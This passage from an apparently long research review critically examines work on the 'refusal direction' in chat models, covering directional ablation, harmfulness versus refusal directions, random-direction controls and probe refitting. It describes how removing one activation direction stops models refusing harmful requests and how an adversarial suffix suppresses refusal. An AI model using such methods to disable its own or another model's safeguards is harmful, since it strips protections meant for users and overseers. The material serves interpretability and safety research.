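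Anthropic also checked whether the features' activity predicts misaligned behaviour when nobody intervenes. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 100 tempting prompts from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misaligned behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Suppressing these features may still change the model's behaviour, but their natural variation explains little of why it behaves well in some answers and badly in others.

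## The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a blackmail letter. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their evidence is causal, and the effects are among the largest in the steering literature.

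### Removing and adding one direction

For each model, the refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, taken at tokens between the instruction and the reply. The direction was then tested in two ways.

In the first test, the researchers removed the direction while the models answered 100 harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of them, but refusals fell sharply without the direction. On Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 percent, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97 to 15 percent. In the second test, the researchers added the direction on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing them. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

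*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an earlier post on the same work, gives the hypothesis behind these tests: many kinds of harmful request activate a single intermediate feature, which triggers refusal. If so, erasing the feature should prevent refusals, and injecting it should cause them. Both predictions held, and Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. They leave open whether it represents "harm", "danger", or something people have no word for.

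General damage to the models probably does not explain the first result, because removing the direction lowered scores on most standard benchmarks by less than 1 percent on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, where every model's score fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

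### Refusal phrases

Just before a model replies, its activations carry information about the first word it will write. Refusals tend to open with "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and helpful answers often open with "Sure". A difference in means taken at this point will therefore probably include a component that favours one opening over the other.

How Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate vectors makes this more of a concern. Their quick measure of refusal was the probability of the tokens that usually begin a model's refusals, such as "I". They preferred the vector whose removal lowered this probability most, so a vector that only promoted "I" would have scored well.

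"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" excluded vectors from the last fifth of the network because a direction there might lie close to the output directions of "I" or "As". Twelve of the 13 chosen vectors came from the first two thirds. The rule is sensible, but it restricts only which layer a vector comes from, not its direction. In the tool-calling experiments, word promotion already explained much of the effect in one model at 79 percent of its depth. Measuring how closely the refusal direction aligns with the output directions of "I" and "As" would have been a more direct check.

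The scoring also counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase anywhere, so a model that declined in unusual language would seem to comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0 percent of the answers whose label was undisputed, compared with 96.3 percent for a trained classifier. For the removal test, the safety classifier also shows that the models did produce harmful content. This doesn't fully rule out word promotion, because a model that fails to open with "I cannot" may carry on and comply. For the addition test, Arditi and colleagues report only the phrase score, which a vector promoting those phrases would raise directly.

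They also asked Llama 3 8B, with the direction removed, to repeat a typical refusal sentence. It did so, and they infer that the intervention works at a higher conceptual level than suppressing words. But the request makes those words almost certain, and as in the earlier example with "wait", a constant push has little effect when one word is already far more likely than the others.

### Harmfulness and refusal

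The two sets of instructions differ in harmfulness, in vocabulary, and in whether the model refuses them. Noël's word counter separated instructions of this kind almost perfectly from vocabulary alone. A direction built from the two sets could represent any of these differences.

One of Arditi and colleagues' own results suggests that the refusal direction represents harmfulness or topic. In four base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse, they found that harmful and harmless instructions also separated along the chat models' refusal direction. They conclude that safety training repurposes an existing representation. That representation is unlikely to have started as a decision to refuse, unless base models already refuse often, as some work cited by Joad and colleagues suggests.

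Another of their results, however, suggests that the direction follows refusal rather than harmfulness. In a small Qwen model, appending a certain string of odd text to harmful requests stops the refusals, although the requests are as harmful as before. The string also lowers the activations' alignment with the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length do not. But it draws the model's attention away from the request too, so the model may no longer detect the harm. The analysis covers one string and one model.

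In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two properties using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, regardless of whether the model refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers after the request, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

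Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. This test can't show what a direction represents, because a model will also refuse to give a cake recipe if the added direction makes it treat the request as dangerous.

To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues devised a reply-inversion test. They follow a request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A word of acceptance now means that the request is harmful. The typical results were:

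| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Toward harmfulness | Certainly |
| | No | Toward refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Away from harmfulness | No |
| | Certainly | Toward refusal | No |

The harmfulness direction leads to refusal words when the model answers a request but to "Certainly" when it judges one, so the direction can't work by promoting a fixed set of words.

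We learn little about the refusal direction from the cake example, since the model would have said "No" anyway. The bomb example is more informative because a direction that represented harm should have left "Certainly" in place, but the answer changed to "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that this direction directly triggers refusal tokens. That is close to the word-promotion explanation, and a vector that only raised the scores of "No", "Sorry" and "cannot" could produce the same pattern. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked what happens without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". The reply was that results are mixed, and that the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer. The effect is therefore not limited to the word "No", though it may still involve a wider set of refusal words.

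Joad and colleagues also checked the refusal direction by holding harmfulness fixed. On Gemma 2 9B, they built one direction in the usual way, by contrasting refused harmful requests with accepted harmless ones. They built a second from refused and accepted harmful requests, and a third from refused and accepted harmless requests. If the usual direction represented refusal alone, all three should be similar, but its cosine similarity was about 0.47 with the second and only 0.10 with the third. The usual direction evidently reflects much besides refusal. The 0.10 is less certain, because refusals of harmless requests are rare and the third direction was less stable. With another dataset, the corresponding similarity was 0.39.

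*HARC* (2026) builds on the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. It treats them as separate directions that some attacks suppress, and describes a training method that links them.

### Random directions and refusal

*The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0 percent to between 1 and 13 percent, so zero is the wrong baseline for a refusal vector. Arditi and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. Their random strings control only for the effect of adding text to a prompt. The omission matters less here than it would for a weaker result, because refusals fell from 95 to 1 percent, a much larger change than random steering produced in *The Rogue Scalpel*.

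Later papers have run such controls. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing random directions reduced refusals only in the smallest model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the broader behaviour of declining to answer because a question is ambiguous, beyond the model's knowledge or unsafe. Random directions caused no clear systematic change there, although this control used a single run.

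Removing a random direction is a weak control, however, because it usually barely changes the activation. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 0.02 percent of an activation's squared length, while a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the activation accounts for 9 percent. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) offers a fairer control, using random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the direction under test. This serves the same purpose for removal as matching the KL divergence does for steering.

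Random directions can also show that a summary score hides important differences. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) examines whether models can tell their own replies from replies whose opening someone else inserted. The measure is a gap, the share of untampered replies that a model accepts as its own minus the share of tampered ones. On four of five models, removing the refusal direction narrowed this gap more than removing any of ten random directions did. On Qwen3-14B, a random direction did about as well:

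| Direction removed from Qwen3-14B | Untampered replies accepted | Tampered replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 42.1% |
| Refusal | 74.1% | 73.6% |
| Random | 84.8% | 87.6% |

Both interventions closed the gap, but the random one did so by making the model accept nearly everything. The two would have seemed to have the same effect if only the gap had been measured.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

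Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety. Joad and colleagues assembled 11 categories of requests, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks a text model can't do, and "humanizing" requests that treat the model as a person. They computed a difference in means for each category on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

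On Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for some categories of request differed widely. The directions for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound unsafe were roughly perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.06), while those for hate speech and crime had a similarity of 0.92. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because directions built from different prompts in the same category nearly always had similarities above 0.95.

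Yet steering along any of these directions seemed to have the same effect. At the highest steering strength, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of harmful requests and 93 to 100 percent of harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. They conclude that the directions act as one shared control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses.

The trouble is that a model that refuses almost everything leaves no room for the directions to differ. Any two vectors strong enough to produce that state would look the same. Lower strengths are more informative. These are the percentages of harmless requests that Gemma refused in a separate set of results covering several strengths:

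| Category used to build the direction | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Hate speech | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| Humanizing requests | 38 | 66 | 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 38 | 47 | 88 |

These gaps could arise because the model is more sensitive to some vectors than to others of equal length. A fairer comparison uses a strength for each direction at which the model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests. At those strengths, it refuses 65 percent of harmless requests with the hate-speech direction, 82 percent with the advice direction and 88 percent with the incomplete-request direction. The test has 100 harmless requests, so the difference between 65 and 88 percent is too large to be chance. The trade-off is therefore similar but not identical across directions. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves remain distinguishable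 at moderate strengths. Results at the lowest strength are harder to interpret, because the model refused only 20 to 29 percent of harmless requests, although the test set was designed so that it would refuse 50 percent without steering.

On Qwen 7B, however, the incomplete-request direction had essentially no effect. Refusals stayed at about 50 percent for both kinds of request, at a strength where the other directions made the model refuse nearly everything.

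The directions also differed in the reasons the models gave for refusing. On Gemma, every refusal under the humanizing direction cited the model's limits as a machine, and every refusal under the professional-advice direction cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker on Llama 3 8B, where safety was the most common reason under the humanizing direction, at 48 percent. Joad and colleagues interpret such differences as style. We would also expect them if each vector promoted the typical opening words of its own category.

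Removing the directions showed the differences between them more clearly than adding them did. On Gemma, removing a direction derived from safety prompts eliminated most refusals in the safety categories, but 34 to 45 percent remained for incomplete, indeterminate, humanizing and unsupported requests. Those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction. Removing most directions built from a single category had little effect. On Gemma, removing the most effective of them eliminated only 14.1 percent of refusals across a mixed set of requests.

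Joad and colleagues report that a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 70 to 87 percent, and they infer a shared core. Their detailed results support this less firmly, because simple mixtures averaged 35 to 46 percent over five random draws. The 70 to 87 percent figures match the best results from other ways of choosing the prompts, and on Qwen 7B the matching figure came from a direction built from a single dataset. The choice of prompts may therefore matter as much as the mixture of categories.

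Their other argument for a shared core uses sparse autoencoders. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on accepted harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features, depending on the layer, were the same in all 11 categories. Ties in the ranking could inflate this overlap. Only a small fraction of such features are active on any one token, so fewer than 1,000 may differ between the two groups. Ties would then fill the rest of each list, perhaps with the same features every time. Repeating the ranking for an unrelated contrast, such as requests about cooking and requests about travel, would show how much overlap to expect by default.

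Differences in topic might also explain the differences between directions. Joad and colleagues labelled the subject of every prompt and found that each category covered many subjects. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then built new directions from them. In the clearest case, refusals that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings had no such effect, and the other three produced increases of only 4 to 7. They compared these counts with those from the unsteered model. Steering with the original directions would be a better baseline, because any refusal vector might change the reasons a model gives.

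The results show that many pushes end in refusal, but not that they act on one internal variable. More than one direction can be sufficient for refusal. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions both cause refusals, although they are almost perpendicular and have opposite effects in the reply-inversion test. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found further directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and these induced refusal slightly better than the difference in means in most models.

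### What removing a direction proves

To claim that a direction is necessary, we need to know what removing it takes away. Elazar and colleagues introduced a strict test for this in 2021, called amnesic probing. They trained a probe for a property, removed the direction it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could detect the property. They then checked whether the model's predictions had become worse. Removing many directions does some damage regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

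Many studies remove only one direction. Jiang tested this shortcut on small models that perform simple tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In a transformer trained on brackets, removing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe trained on the altered activations matched the original probe's accuracy of 1.000. The information was still there, so the drop in the model's accuracy shows that it relied on one particular form of the information, not that it needed the information itself.

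A small effect can be just as misleading. In the pretrained model Mamba, removing one direction lowered accuracy on another task by only 0.02 percent, but removing all the directions that a linear probe could use destroyed most of the model's performance. Across two pretrained models, full removal lowered accuracy by 71 and 89 percent, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 3 percent. Jiang therefore argues that researchers should refit the probe after an ablation before claiming that anything was necessary.

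Information can survive the removal of a probe's direction because the model may store it in more than one place. Suppose a model stores the same value $y$, either 1 or −1, in two places, so that its activation is $(y, y)$, and a probe reads only the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second place. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, so we can't tell from either result whether the model needs $y$.

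Arditi and colleagues removed a difference in means instead of a probe's weights, and this works better in the example. The difference in means points along $(1, 1)$, so removing it leaves $(0, 0)$. In general, if $v$ is the difference between the averages of two groups, the difference that remains after ablation is

$$v - \frac{v \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v = 0.$$

A linear probe trained to separate two groups with the same average does no better than a constant guess. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) relies on this result when it describes directional ablation as removing all linearly accessible information about the concept. The paper also warns that the altered activations may not be meaningful to the model, and in one recurrent model the output became nonsense. Arditi and colleagues' benchmark scores rule out this failure in their models.

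But the guarantee covers only the layer, token position and prompts used to compute $v$. Elsewhere in the network, harmful and harmless requests may differ along other directions, and removing $v$ leaves those differences in place. One of Arditi and colleagues' examples suggests that some information about harm survives. They asked Llama 3 8B which of five requests it should reject, and with the direction removed it chose the same three as the normal model, though its explanations no longer made sense.

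Refitting harmfulness probes at every layer after the ablation would properly test whether the model still recognises harm. If the probes failed, the ablation might stop refusals by preventing that recognition. If they still worked, the model would recognise harm but no longer act on it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with some jailbreak prompts, which suppressed the refusal signal but left the request's activations grouped with those of harmful requests.
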